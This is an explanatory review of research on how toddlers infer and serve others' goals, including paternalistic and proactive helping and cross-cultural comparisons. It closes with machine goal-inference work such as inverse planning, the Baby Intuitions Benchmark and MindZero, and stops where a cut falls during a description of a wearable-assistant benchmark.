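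These results show that three-year-olds look beyond the literal request, but not how far. An intact cup serves both the woman's immediate aim and her further purpose. To find out which one the child is responding to, researchers would have to provide no usable cup and see whether the child brings a bottle instead.

Two-year-olds may also give people what they need instead of what they ask for. Anderson and Martin (2023), in *What you really want*, taught 40 of them to play music by dropping blocks into a tube. A second experimenter, who could see the red blocks but not the green ones, then said she saw a block and asked for it so she could play a song. When both colours worked, 19 of 20 toddlers gave her a red block. When only the green blocks worked, 15 of 20 gave her a green one. In a follow-up, 20 other toddlers also learned that only green blocks played music, but the experimenter wanted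 a block for a tower. Nine gave her a green block and 11 a red one, so toddlers did not favour the musical blocks when she wanted one for something other than music.

A simpler explanation, however, is that toddlers who chose a green block were repeating an answer they had just practised. Before the test, the first experimenter had asked each child for a block that made the tube play a song, and had corrected any mistakes. The follow-up does not rule this out, because the children had not practised an answer for the tower. The experimenter also never pointed at a block, because young children find it hard to ignore a pointing finger, so it is unclear whether two-year-olds would override a request as explicit as the one for the broken cup.

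### When children trust the request

Three-year-olds do not always correct a bad request. Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2019), in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, tested 40 German children with an adult who needed a long stick to get a marble out of a box but sometimes reached for one that was too short. When both sticks were in plain view, children gave her the long one in 78% of these trials, compared with 38% when there was no marble to get. When covers hid the difference in length from the adult, they gave her the long one 33% of the time when there was a marble and 35% when there wasn't.

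This is odd, because an adult who cannot see that a stick is too short needs correction more. Hepach and colleagues suggest that children deferred to her because she might have seen something they had not. But the adult in Martin and Olson's study could not see the fault either, and most children corrected her. Perhaps children could be more certain that a cup with a hole would not work than that a partly covered stick was too short.

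Eight chimpanzees took part in a similar experiment, with straws and a box of juice. When their partner reached for the short straw, they gave the long one about half the time, whether or not the juice was there. This is better evidence that chimpanzees do not help paternalistically, by correcting a request, than that they give others what they ask for.

### What people want and what is good for them

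The woman with the broken cup would presumably welcome the correction. Martin, Lin and Olson (2016), in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, distinguish cases like hers from a stronger form of paternalism, in which the person knows the facts and still wants something harmful. Their example is a child who asks for a working lighter to play with and gets a toy instead.

They tested this with 100 five-year-olds. Each watched a video of another child asking for a snack and thought that child was in a different room or school. In some groups, the child's mother then said that chocolate always made the child really sick, and the child agreed. In the others, she said only that the child had been sick. The five-year-old then chose which of two snacks to send.

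| Snack requested | Alternative | Chocolate causes sickness | Sent the requested snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | Not mentioned | 15 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | Yes | 5 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | Not mentioned | 17 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Carrots | Chocolate | Not mentioned | 15 of 20 |

Most five-year-olds overrode the request only when they could send something else that was sweet. When asked, nearly all of them remembered what the other child wanted, so they had not overridden the request because they forgot it. Most also sent carrots to a child who asked for carrots, so they were not just sending their own favourite. Martin and colleagues conclude that the five-year-olds were weighing the other child's enjoyment against the risk of sickness.

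The children's reasons are less clear. Of the 15 who sent fruit snacks, apparently to protect the other child, only four mentioned sickness when asked to explain their choice. Martin and colleagues also note that children may have wanted to avoid blame or earn gratitude.

Children may care about someone's welfare well before they will overrule that person. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013), in *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, found that infants of 12 and 18 months pointed out an unpleasant object hidden in an adult's way. They did this less often if the object was pleasant or the adult had seen someone put it there. A warning is easier to give than a refusal because it leaves the adult free to decide.

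### Problems that nobody has noticed

Sometimes people do not ask for help because they do not know that anything is wrong. Warneken (2013), in *Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents*, studied whether toddlers help in this situation. In his first experiment, an adult dropped an object either without noticing or on purpose, while the child was busy with something else. Children picked it up more often after the accident, and increasingly so between 21 and 31 months.

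In the second experiment, the adult failed to notice the accident in both conditions. The conditions differed only in whether the adult had earlier picked up a fallen can or left it on the floor, according to *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017), a later study that used Warneken's procedure in rural Vanuatu. By 25 months, children returned the can only if the adult had previously wanted it back. The share who helped at least once when help was needed rose from 33% at 22 months to 50% at 25 months and 75% at 28 months.

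The adult did not reach or look worried, so these children had to remember what the adult wanted and notice that the can was now in the wrong place.

Infants may recognise that someone needs help before they can help themselves. Köster (2016), in *Cognitive and Motivational Underpinnings of Early Helping Behavior*, describes an experiment in which 71 infants aged 9 to 18 months watched picture stories about two characters. An obstacle kept one from reaching a ball, while the other could reach a ball unaided. When a third character leaned in to help, infants looked more often at the one who was stuck. They then looked longer if the helper gave a ball to the character who didn't need help.

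Infants showed neither pattern when plain geometric shapes replaced the two characters. But each infant saw only one trial with shapes, compared with six with characters, so the control was a weak test. In a follow-up in Kyoto, 16-month-olds showed both patterns, but 10-month-olds showed only one, looking longer at the misplaced help. The results differ from those of Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, whose 12-month-olds did not seem to expect a helper to be useful. One possible reason is that handing over a ball is easier to follow than clearing a path.

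In the first experiment, infants' looking did not predict whether they helped an adult. Helping rose from about 11% at 9 to 11 months to about 70% at 15 to 18 months. Köster suggests that infants understand needs early but must develop motor and social skills before they can act on that understanding. In Kyoto, looking was linked to helping only among 16-month-olds with better fine motor or social skills. But the characters in these stories needed exactly what they were reaching for, so the experiments do not show when infants begin to distinguish a need from a request.

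### Helping someone who is mistaken

A child can correct the woman with the broken cup without thinking about her beliefs. It is enough to know that she wants to drink and that the other cup works. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding*, designed a task in which the right way to help depends on what an adult believes:

1. A man puts a toy in one of two boxes.
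2. A second adult and the child move the toy to the other box, either while he is away or while he watches.
3. The man tries to open the first box, which is now empty, and cannot.
4. If he was away, he probably thinks the toy is still there, so the child should get it from the other box. If he watched, he must want the empty box open, so the child should open it.

Among two-and-a-half-year-olds, 83% fetched the toy when the man had been away, and 75% opened the empty box when he had watched. Eighteen-month-olds behaved similarly. Sixteen-month-olds usually fetched the toy when the man had been away, but chose at chance when he had watched.

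Allen (2015), in *How to help*, doubts that the children were reasoning about beliefs, because moving the toy in the man's absence was a trick that focused their attention on the toy and gave them reason to expect him to look for it. About 60% of the two-and-a-half-year-olds in this condition tried to tell him that the toy had moved before he had failed to open anything. Allen also points out that the researchers excluded about as many infants as they kept.

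To test his explanation, Allen changed which box the man tried to open. The man now went to the box that held the toy, though the trick should have made him think it was empty. A child who considered his belief should have concluded that he wanted an empty box. Yet 82% of children aged three to five chose the box with the toy, about the same as the 84% in a repeat of the original condition.

Allen's test also has a weakness, because the man was already pulling at the box with the toy in it, and a child could choose that box just by finishing what he had started. Even five-year-olds, who can usually reason about false beliefs, chose it. The test therefore suggests that children don't need to reason about beliefs in this task, but not that toddlers are unable to understand them.

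Attempts to replicate the original result have had mixed success. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, found the same difference between conditions in 28 children aged 18 to 32 months. But after a second study with 54 children, they argued that toddlers consider what the man has reason to do in the situation, not what he believes. Other researchers tried the task with 41 infants aged 18 months, then with a group of 97, and did not get the original result either time.

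Buttelmann and colleagues have since used a second task, in which a box for blocks secretly holds a spoon. Nothing moves between boxes, so children cannot rely on a rule that people look for things where they left them. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues conclude in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that the wider dispute is unresolved. The helping task is therefore weak evidence that 18-month-olds use people's mistaken beliefs to work out what they want.

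### Serving a person or upholding a rule

A child who will not pass the woman a broken cup may be thinking more about how cups should be used than about what she needs. Children learn early how people normally do things, and may correct her because people don't drink from cups with holes in them. Some of the procedures make this explanation more plausible. In the experiment with the sticks, for example, an experimenter reminded the child how to play the game and told the adult that she needed the correct stick.

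Children's willingness to hand over broken objects for the bin does not help decide the matter, because broken things normally go in the bin. The play dough is more informative, because children did not object when a cup was used to cut it, which is not a normal use for a cup. Warneken's second experiment also counts against a general rule about tidiness, because the can lay on the floor in both conditions and only the adult's wishes differed. If five-year-olds had been enforcing a ban on chocolate, they would be expected to send carrots instead.

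Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, asked children aged 3 to 12 to predict what a character would do when someone asked for a cup to drink from, not knowing it was broken. Of 129 children, 77 expected a classmate to give the intact cup, but only 45 of 120 expected an enemy to do so. Children seem to regard giving the intact cup as a kindness that an enemy might withhold by doing exactly as asked. But younger children were less likely to expect anyone to give the intact cup, so these results are weak evidence about three-year-olds' own motives.

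In Martin and Olson's play dough task, either cup would work, so the task could not show whether children cared about the woman's purpose or about the normal use of cups. A better test would make the unusual object the useful one. For example, the woman could want to sprinkle water on seedlings and ask for the intact cup, not knowing that the other has small holes in the bottom. Children should offer the cup with holes if they care about her purpose, but give her the intact one if they care about how cups are normally used.

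Researchers could also have someone quietly swap the broken cup for an intact one before the woman pours her water. A child who wanted her to have a drink would have no reason to intervene, but a child who wanted her to follow the rule might still tell her she had asked for the wrong cup.

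## How helping varies across cultures

Most of the toddlers in helping experiments so far lived in Europe or North America. Psychologists who have run similar tests elsewhere sometimes describe early helping as universal. This could mean that toddlers help in every society, that they start at the same age and help equally often, or that they help for the same reasons. For example, toddlers in two villages might return pens equally often, but in one village because they notice that someone needs the pen, and in the other because their mothers always have them pick things up.

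### Whether toddlers help everywhere

In *Early Social Cognition in Three Cultural Contexts* (2011), Callaghan, Moll and colleagues gave the same helping tasks to 36 children in a small Canadian university town, 30 in villages in the Peruvian Andes and 45 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, India. The children were about 18 or 24 months old. The researchers used five of the tasks that Warneken and Tomasello had given German toddlers, but replaced the cabinet with a cardboard box. One group saw a woman who needed help, and a control group saw her do similar things without needing it.

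In all three countries and at both ages, children performed the helpful action more often when the woman had a problem than when she didn't. The researchers found nearly all the materials locally. In Peru and India, they tested children in village halls, courtyards, disused schools and, once, a tent.

Aime and colleagues studied helping on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu where families grow much of their own food and the villages have no electricity or running water. They tested reactive helping, in which a child responds to a cue such as a reach, and proactive helping, in which the other person has not noticed the problem. For the proactive test they used Warneken's procedure with the fallen can. They recruited every child aged two to five in three villages but had only 19 children after exclusions. The children helped more often when the experimenter had shown that she wanted the object.

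The children on Tanna were almost four years old on average, whereas Warneken found proactive helping in North American children at 25 months. The study therefore shows that children on Tanna help proactively, but it does not show at what age they start.

Toddlers' ability to recognise a need also seems widespread. In the doctoral thesis *The impact of the socio-cultural learning environment and gender on the development*, Tuohy (2025) reports early sensitivity to other people's needs among infants in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom. Whether the Ugandan infants helped depended partly on their motor and social skills.

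Toddlers have responded to need in several very different societies, which is fairly good evidence that they help everywhere. But researchers have tested only a few communities, and a single clear exception would refute the claim.

### Strangers, translations and unfamiliar objects

If toddlers in one country help less than toddlers in another, the difference may come from how they were tested. In India, a local woman ran Callaghan and colleagues' tasks, but in Peru the testers were two bilingual Canadians. In Vanuatu, Aime and colleagues trained a local woman to run the tasks. Assistants translated the script into Bislama, an official language there, and then into the village dialect. After each step, another assistant translated it back into English to catch changes in meaning. This makes it more likely that children heard instructions with the same meaning, but the instructions may still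 sound more like a request in one language than in another.

Children may also differ in how they respond to an unfamiliar adult. Corbit, Callaghan and Svetlova (2020), in *Toddlers' costly helping in three societies*, excluded nine children because they would not engage with the experimenter during the warm-up. Six of them were in India, two in Peru and one in Canada. These numbers are too small to show that Indian toddlers are shyer with strangers, but researchers could easily mistake shyness for unwillingness to help.

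Callaghan and colleagues' imitation tests suggest that unfamiliar objects can matter too. Infants in the three countries imitated about equally often when adults used everyday things such as brooms and washing cloths, but the Indian infants imitated less in some tests with unfamiliar objects. In one of these tests, a version of Meltzoff's procedure, an adult tried and failed to stack two blocks, fit a clothespin into a pipe and put a ring over a funnel. At about 15 and 18 months, infants in India completed fewer of these actions than infants in Canada or Peru, although most of the Indian 18-month-olds completed at least two of the three.

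The Indian infants did as well as the others after seeing the adult succeed with the same objects, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference. But unfamiliarity may have made it harder for them to work out what the adult was trying to do. This is a reason to compare helping rates across cultures cautiously, because a child who has trouble interpreting an unusual scene will not help with it.

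### Whether toddlers start at the same age and help equally often

Callaghan and colleagues found no reliable difference in helping between the three countries at 18 months. At 24 months, the Canadian children helped more than the Indian children, and probably more than the Peruvian children, though the difference from the Peruvian children did not reach statistical significance. The evidence for similarity at 18 months is weak because only five Peruvian children of that age saw the woman struggle.

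*Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* (Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences. The researchers followed 43 infants in and around York, England, and 39 in a rural part of Masindi District, Uganda. At 18 months, each infant watched an adult drop a water bottle or a jar lid on the far side of a small table. The adult either said "Oops!" and reached for it, or said "There" and turned to something else. Most infants were tested once with their mother and once with an experimenter.

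The researchers planned the procedure with Ugandan research assistants. They chose objects that infants in both places knew and tested the Ugandan infants outdoors. Mothers in York heard their instructions through an earpiece. The assistants expected Ugandan mothers to find this disturbing, so an assistant quietly repeated the instructions to them instead. The table shows how many infants fetched the object.

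| Who dropped the object | Did the adult need it? | Uganda | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimenter | Yes | 64% | 48% |
| An experimenter | No | 11% | 24% |
| The infant's mother | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| The infant's mother | No | 11% | 56% |

Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues counted infants as helpers only if they fetched the object when the adult needed it and left it alone when she did not. By this measure, the Ugandan infants were more likely to help than the British infants. When their mothers needed the object, infants in both places fetched it about equally often, but the British infants scored lower because more than half of them also fetched an object their mother had dropped on purpose.

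British mothers mentioned tidying up more often than any other way their infants helped at home, so many of these infants may have been following a household routine. On this measure, an infant who picks things up out of habit cannot count as a helper, even if the infant also understands when someone needs help. The result with mothers is therefore evidence that the Ugandan infants were more selective, but weaker evidence that they were more willing to help.

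The Ugandan infants also fetched the object for the experimenter more often when she needed it. With mothers and the experimenter taken together, more of the Ugandan infants fetched it before the adult said that she could not reach it. Shyness does not easily explain the difference between the countries, because infants in both places were about as likely to help the experimenter as their mother, and most had met the experimenter before. The difference may not extend to other prosocial behaviour. Buryn-Weitzel reports in her doctoral thesis that infants in the two countries were about equally likely to share a toy.

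The comparisons of Germany with India and Brazil are harder to interpret because they had no control condition. Giner Torréns and Kärtner reported in 2017 that 18-month-olds in Delhi were more likely to help an experimenter than those in Münster, Germany. A 2016 study by Köster, Kärtner and others compared toddlers aged 18 to 30 months in Münster, São Paulo and rural Brazil. According to Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues, the three groups helped an experimenter about equally, but the German toddlers helped their own mothers more than either Brazilian group did. But Aime and colleagues say the study found more helping in rural Brazil than in urban Germany.

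Cultural differences may be larger when helping means giving something up. Corbit and colleagues tested 100 children aged 16 to 36 months, 31 in Canada, 35 in India and 34 in Peru. An experimenter pretended to be thirsty, to have pricked her finger, or to be too hot or too cold. She gave as many as seven increasingly explicit hints that she needed a cup, a ball, or something such as a fan or a scarf. The objects were hers in half the trials and the child's in the other half. Parents had received the child's objects about a week earlier so that the child would come to see them as their own.

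In all three countries, older children were more likely than younger ones to hand over the experimenter's objects. Helping with their own objects increased with age in Canada, stayed about the same in Peru and decreased in India. Corbit and colleagues had predicted the decrease in India, where toddlers own few things and begin to own them only in their third year. Of the Indian mothers, 60% said their child owned anything, and these children had 1.5 things on average. Peruvian children had about five and Canadian parents estimated more than 50, so an Indian child who hands over one object gives up a much larger share of their possessions than a Canadian child does.

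The researchers had expected Canadian children to give at a similar rate at every age, so ownership did not predict the whole pattern. Each country's trend also depends on about 30 children spread over 20 months of age. Giving away one's own cup is closer to sharing than to instrumental helping, and offering a ball to someone with a sore finger is closer to comforting. The study therefore shows less about whether children in these countries differ in how readily they give instrumental help, such as handing back a stranger's pen.

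Toddlers seem to help more often in some places than in others, but the differences do not put countries in a consistent order. Indian toddlers helped less than Canadian ones in one study and more than German ones in another, but the two Indian samples came from very different places, a village in Andhra Pradesh and Delhi. It is even less clear whether helping starts at the same age, because most of these studies tested toddlers who were already old enough to help. Mothers in Callaghan and colleagues' study put the start at about 15 months in Canada, 16 in Peru and 17 in India, but they may have had different ideas of what counts as helping.

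### Whether toddlers help for the same reasons

Callaghan and colleagues also asked mothers why children begin to help. In Canada, 65% said that children copy others. Peruvian mothers were most likely to say that helping is natural (42%), and Indian mothers were most likely to say that children sense what others need (43%). These answers don't establish why children help, but mothers' beliefs could affect how they treat a toddler who tries to join in.

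Researchers use the term scaffolding for what a caregiver does to draw a child into a task. In the 2016 study of Germany and Brazil, Brazilian mothers mostly used assertive scaffolding, which means making serious, insistent requests. German mothers mostly used deliberate scaffolding, which means asking politely, pleading and giving reasons. Toddlers in rural Brazil helped more if their mothers were more assertive, while those in Münster helped more if their mothers were more deliberate.

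Mothers seem to adopt their culture's style of scaffolding at about the time infants start to help. *Culture-Specific Socialization in the First Year Predicts Infants' Prosocial Development* (Koester, Periard and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 German and 87 Japanese infants at 10 and 16 months. By 16 months, German mothers tended to use deliberate scaffolding, and Japanese mothers used what the researchers call sensitive scaffolding.

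The mothers in York and Masindi also approached helping differently. When their infants were 18 months old, 86% of the Ugandan mothers said they expected their child to help, compared with 36% of the British mothers. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues also asked about six ways of encouraging children to help, including showing them how, praising them and rewarding them. But here the British mothers reported using more, five on average, compared with between two and three for the Ugandan mothers.

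In York, infants were more likely to help if their mothers used more of these methods. In Masindi, the number of methods made no detectable difference, but infants were more likely to help if their mothers had placed more weight on relational goals, such as obedience and harmony, than on goals such as independence. Mothers' expectations differed greatly between the two places but did not predict helping in either.

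One possible explanation is that Ugandan infants learn to help by being around people who take helping for granted, while British infants need more encouragement. But the six methods are more typical of Western families, so the questions may have missed what Ugandan mothers do, such as letting an infant join in without comment. Only mothers who said that their infant already helped answered all the questions, which left 29 mothers in Uganda. The evidence that these methods mattered more in York than in Masindi was only just statistically reliable. Families in York were also much wealthier, and their infants had fewer older siblings to watch.

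### When groups and individuals show different patterns

A larger 2026 study by Vreden and colleagues followed 273 infants and their mothers in the United Kingdom, rural Uganda and urban Uganda, according to Durham University's *Babies learning to help in Uganda and the UK*. In one kind of task, nobody told the infant to help. In the other, the mother got her child to do something simple, such as putting objects away.

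Vreden and colleagues found that Ugandan infants spontaneously helped more than British infants, but helped less when asked. The second result is surprising because Ugandan mothers were more assertive than British mothers, and infants of more assertive mothers helped more, both spontaneously and when asked.

These findings are compatible. Comparing individual infants shows whether those with more assertive mothers help more, but a comparison between countries is also affected by the countries' other differences. The invented figures below show how requested helping could be more common among infants of assertive mothers but less common in the country with more of these mothers.

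| Country | Infants of less assertive mothers who help | Infants of more assertive mothers who help | Mothers who are more assertive | All infants who help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 70% | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| Uganda | 50% | 60% | 80% | 58% |

In both countries, infants of more assertive mothers are ten percentage points more likely to help. But British infants are 20 points more likely to help than Ugandan infants whose mothers are equally assertive. So although Ugandan mothers are more assertive on average, Ugandan infants help less overall. Concluding from these country averages that assertive requests make infants less helpful would be a mistake, sometimes called the ecological fallacy.

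The British infants in the study may have had more practice with the kind of task their mothers gave them, which was to put objects away. The mothers in York reported that their infants often put toys away at home.

Infants with more assertive mothers help more spontaneously, and mothers' assertiveness and infants' spontaneous helping are both higher in Uganda. This does not show that Ugandan infants help more because their mothers are more assertive. The link among individuals also does not prove that assertiveness makes infants helpful, since mothers may insist more when they know that their child can do the task.

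The study also complicates the idea that infants come to help in a different way in each culture. In Münster, helping was associated with deliberate scaffolding, whereas Vreden and colleagues found a link with assertiveness in both the UK and Uganda. Perhaps a clear request encourages most infants to help, whatever the usual style of mothers around them.

### Children who pitch in without being asked

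Barbara Rogoff and her colleagues have studied Indigenous-heritage communities in Mexico and elsewhere in the Americas, where children often take part in family work without being told to. The researchers call this learning by observing and pitching in. Children watch adults work and join in when they can, instead of having separate lessons or chores designed for children.

In *Cultural variation in the early development of initiative in children's prosocial helping*, Coppens and Rogoff (2021) examined whether this affects how helping develops after toddlerhood. They interviewed 32 Mexican-heritage mothers and 32 middle-class European American mothers, all living in the United States. In each group, 20 mothers had a child aged two or three, and 12 had a child aged six or seven.

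According to the mothers, most of the two- and three-year-olds helped on their own initiative. The interviews suggested that the two communities diverge later. This fits earlier evidence that older children in some communities keep helping voluntarily, while those in others come to resist housework. If so, children who help similarly at two may not keep helping for the same reasons, or at all.

The anthropologist David Lancy has suggested that children might become less willing to help when parents keep them out of chores as toddlers. In societies he describes as focused on babies, parents tend to see a toddler's help as interference, so they do chores while the child naps or provide pretend work to keep the child busy. By the time the child could be useful, the wish to join in has faded, and the parents have to teach helping. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues did not find this pattern in York,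 where mothers reported no pretend work and described many of the same chores as mothers in Masindi.

Mothers' reports may not accurately reflect what children do. All 42 British mothers who answered the question said their 18-month-olds helped at home, compared with 27 of 37 Ugandan mothers, yet the Ugandan infants did better in the experiment. Coppens and Rogoff interviewed mothers of different children at the two ages, so they did not follow any child over time to see whether that child became more or less willing to help.

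Kärtner (2018) argues in *Beyond dichotomies* that early helping comes from both children's own inclinations and the way caregivers organise their experience. The evidence fits this view, but it does not show that toddlers in different societies have different motives. A mother's firm requests might make her child more concerned about others, more used to obeying, or just better at the task. Researchers could compare motives by running experiments in places such as York and Masindi to see whether toddlers in both are equally content when someone else helps first, and equally ready to help when nobody is watching.

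## Machines that infer goals from failed actions

A robot that sees a man reach for a marker and miss has the same problem as a toddler, since the movement alone does not show what he wants. Engineers can program the robot with assumptions about people, such as that they take efficient routes to their goals, or they can train it on a large number of examples and let it learn whatever regularities it finds.

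Failed actions are the best test of whether a machine infers goals, as they are with toddlers. When people get what they reach for, a machine that has only learned what usually happens next will mostly give the same answers as one that infers goals.

### Robots, demonstrations and bad plans

Computer scientist Rajesh Rao and Andrew Meltzoff began applying infant research to robots in the 2000s. In their Bayesian model of imitation, a robot first learns what its own actions do, then uses that knowledge to infer the goal of a person's action. It can then pursue the goal in its own way, which is useful if it has a gripper instead of a hand. In a 2015 version, a robot learned to copy people arranging objects on a table and requested help when its uncertainty about what to do was too high.

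Most robots that learn from demonstrations treat the demonstration as correct. In 2011, Grollman and Billard had a robot learn from people's failed attempts by avoiding their mistakes. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson combined successful and failed demonstrations. In both projects the robot was told which demonstrations had failed, but nobody tells a toddler that the adult has failed to pull the dumbbell apart.

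In inverse planning, the observer asks which goal would make an action a sensible choice, so this label is not needed. The usual version allows for mistakes by assuming that people sometimes pick a worse option at random. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses this version and notes that it can account for random errors but not for other flaws in people's planning, such as not thinking far enough ahead.

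Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues addressed this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their method works roughly like this:

1. The observer starts with a set of possible goals.
2. For each goal, it simulates people who search through a limited number of moves, act on the best partial plan they find, and then plan again.
3. Each time the real person acts, the observer gives more weight to the simulations that match, and extends their plans only as far as it needs to.
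4. The goals in the simulations with the most weight are the likeliest.

In an invented example, a player in a video game has one key, which breaks after one use. A short route to a red gem has two locked doors, and a long route has one. A blue gem lies in the open. She uses her key on the first door of the short route, then finds the second. Because the key has broken, she can no longer get the red gem. The table shows what two observers would conclude if they had initially thought each gem was equally likely to be her goal.

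| How the observer thinks she plans | Chance of opening that door if she wants red | Chance if she wants blue | Probability that she wants red |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end, with random slips | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A few steps ahead | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The first observer gets the player's goal badly wrong, inferring that she wants the blue gem. A player who wanted the red gem and planned the whole route would almost never ruin her chance of getting it, while opening a door on the way to the blue gem would only waste time. The second observer recognises that someone who wanted the red gem could easily make this mistake.

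Modeling people as limited planners doesn't account for failures to carry out a good plan. In Meltzoff's test, for example, the adult has a good plan for pulling the dumbbell apart, but his hand slips. In 2021, Alanqary and colleagues extended the approach, which already covered bad plans, to include such slips and cases where people confuse one goal with a similar one.

Possible goals are easy to list for a game but not for a kitchen. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a method that proposes goals based on the scene and then checks them by inverse planning. For example, if someone is spelling a word with lettered blocks and has put an "i" on top of an "n", the method might propose "pink".

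### Infants and machines watching the same videos

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned classic infant experiments into animations that researchers can use to test both infants and computers. A simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid seen from above. In each test, the agent behaves consistently in eight videos, such as by always going to the same one of two objects. Two endings follow, one that fits the agent's apparent goal and one that only resembles the earlier videos.

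Researchers measure how long infants look at each ending. For a computer, they measure its largest error in predicting the agent's next movement or the next frame, and count it as correct if that error is larger for the unexpected ending. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The first networks learned from 28,000 background episodes that showed the elements of the tests separately. For example, some episodes had obstacles but only one object, while others had two objects but no obstacles. To do well on the tests, a network had to combine what it had learned. The table compares these networks with two later systems and with 11-month-olds.

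| What the observer should expect | Infants showed this | Networks, 2021 | Bayesian model, 2022 | Video transformer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to its usual object, not its usual place | Yes | 26–48% | 99.7% | 82% |
| A new agent may want something else | No | 48–50% | 99% | 49% |
| The agent takes the other object only if its usual one is blocked | No | 74–82% | 99.7% | 90% |
| An efficient agent takes the direct route | Yes | 95–99.5% | 96% | 98% |
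| An agent that has been inefficient may stay so | No | 50–74% | 97% | 30% |
| The agent fetches a key only when it needs one | No | 67–80% | 98.5% | 93% |

The network that scored 26% had learned to predict that the agent would go to a particular place. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of what it had done before.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested infants over video calls, with 47 to 49 per task in the main experiment. The infants had the expected reaction in only two of the six tasks. The result for the usual object was borderline, though a smaller first experiment had also found it.

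For the other four tasks, a high score therefore means that a machine gave the answers the designers wanted, which may not be how an infant would respond. By the researchers' measure, an imaginary observer with no expectations resembled the infants more closely than any of the networks did. The researchers also suggest that infants expect an agent to act efficiently in new surroundings even if it acted inefficiently before. If so, the transformer's 30% may be closer to infants' expectations than the Bayesian model's 97%, but the infant results on this task are too weak to tell.

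The Bayesian model comes from Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They built in the assumptions that each agent has its own preferences and its own degree of efficiency, and the model estimated both from the eight videos. It had a large advantage over the networks because it received the position of every object directly, while they had to work from images. The researchers also built in how keys and locks work. The model's scores show that the assumptions about agents are enough to solve the tasks when the model is also given a description of the rest of the world.

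Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer on the same background episodes. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models. Theirs reached 82% on the first task without built-in preferences, so better network design can make up for some of what the earlier networks lacked. But it also learned shortcuts, such as often predicting that a barrier would vanish even though the agent had not used the key, probably because in training the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached the object.

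This transformer had about 770,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while current language models have billions. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that small networks benefit from assumptions about goals, but weak evidence about large ones. It is also hard to compare how much experience infants and machines need, because the infants saw only eight videos before each test but had spent 11 months watching people. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) instead uses developmental tasks to test small language models trained on the kind of language that young children hear.

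In the infant experiments, every video ended with the agent reaching an object. The benchmark therefore tests whether an observer can learn a goal from successes, but not whether it can recognise one from a failed attempt.

### Using a planner as a teacher

An assumption about people can also help to train a machine without being part of the finished system. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, used this approach to teach small language models to infer a person's goal while the person is still acting. Nobody labelled the goals. The model proposed several, gave each a probability, and received a reward that depended on how well they explained the person's actions:

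reward = Σ qᵢ × log[P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to its i-th guess. The first sum favours goals that are plausible and would explain the actions. The second part, the entropy term, favours spreading probability over several guesses.

In the earlier example of the man stretching towards a ball, the products for the ball, the bear and no object were 0.200, 0.033 and 0.067. A model that put all its probability on the ball would get a reward of −1.61, and one that gave all three equal probability would get −1.47. The probabilities from Bayes' theorem, 0.67, 0.11 and 0.22, would get −1.20, the highest possible for these products. The reward therefore pushes the model towards the answer that inverse planning would give.

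Zhang and colleagues scored each model by how much a helper sped up a partner by acting on the model's guesses. In a grid world, the partner wanted to bring two coloured blocks together. In a simulated home, the partner did chores such as setting the table.

| System | Speed-up in the grid world | Speed-up in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Small Qwen model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
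| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

The small Qwen models have about four billion parameters, and the grid world used a version that can read images. There, the larger models kept changing their guesses, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block in time. They also had to answer without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time. Stronger models have come out since.

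Gemini-3-Flash did nearly as well in the home as the specially trained MindZero model, which suggests that general training can teach a model a lot about household goals. In a trial with 12 people, Gemini-3-Flash sped them up by 23.4%, compared with 19.7% for MindZero. The trial was too small to show which model was better.

In the grid world, a planner calculated the probability of each action, so the training relied on something like the efficiency assumption. The method also worked in the home, where a language model estimated these probabilities instead. An explicit planner is therefore not essential when a language model can already predict people's behavior reasonably well.

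Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered most in the home. Without a check on whether a goal was plausible, the speed-up fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. This check stopped the model from getting an easy reward by listing every object in the house as part of the goal. The speed-up fell to 10.3% when the model could make only one guess, and to 5.2% without the entropy term. Tracking several possible goals seems to matter more than having prior information about which goals are common.

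### Guessing what help someone wants

In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested models on more realistic scenes. They had 348 people wear camera glasses and act out everyday situations, which produced 3,477 recordings. In one script, someone sorting recycling is left with an item of a different type, and the assistant should offer to look up whether it can go in the bin.

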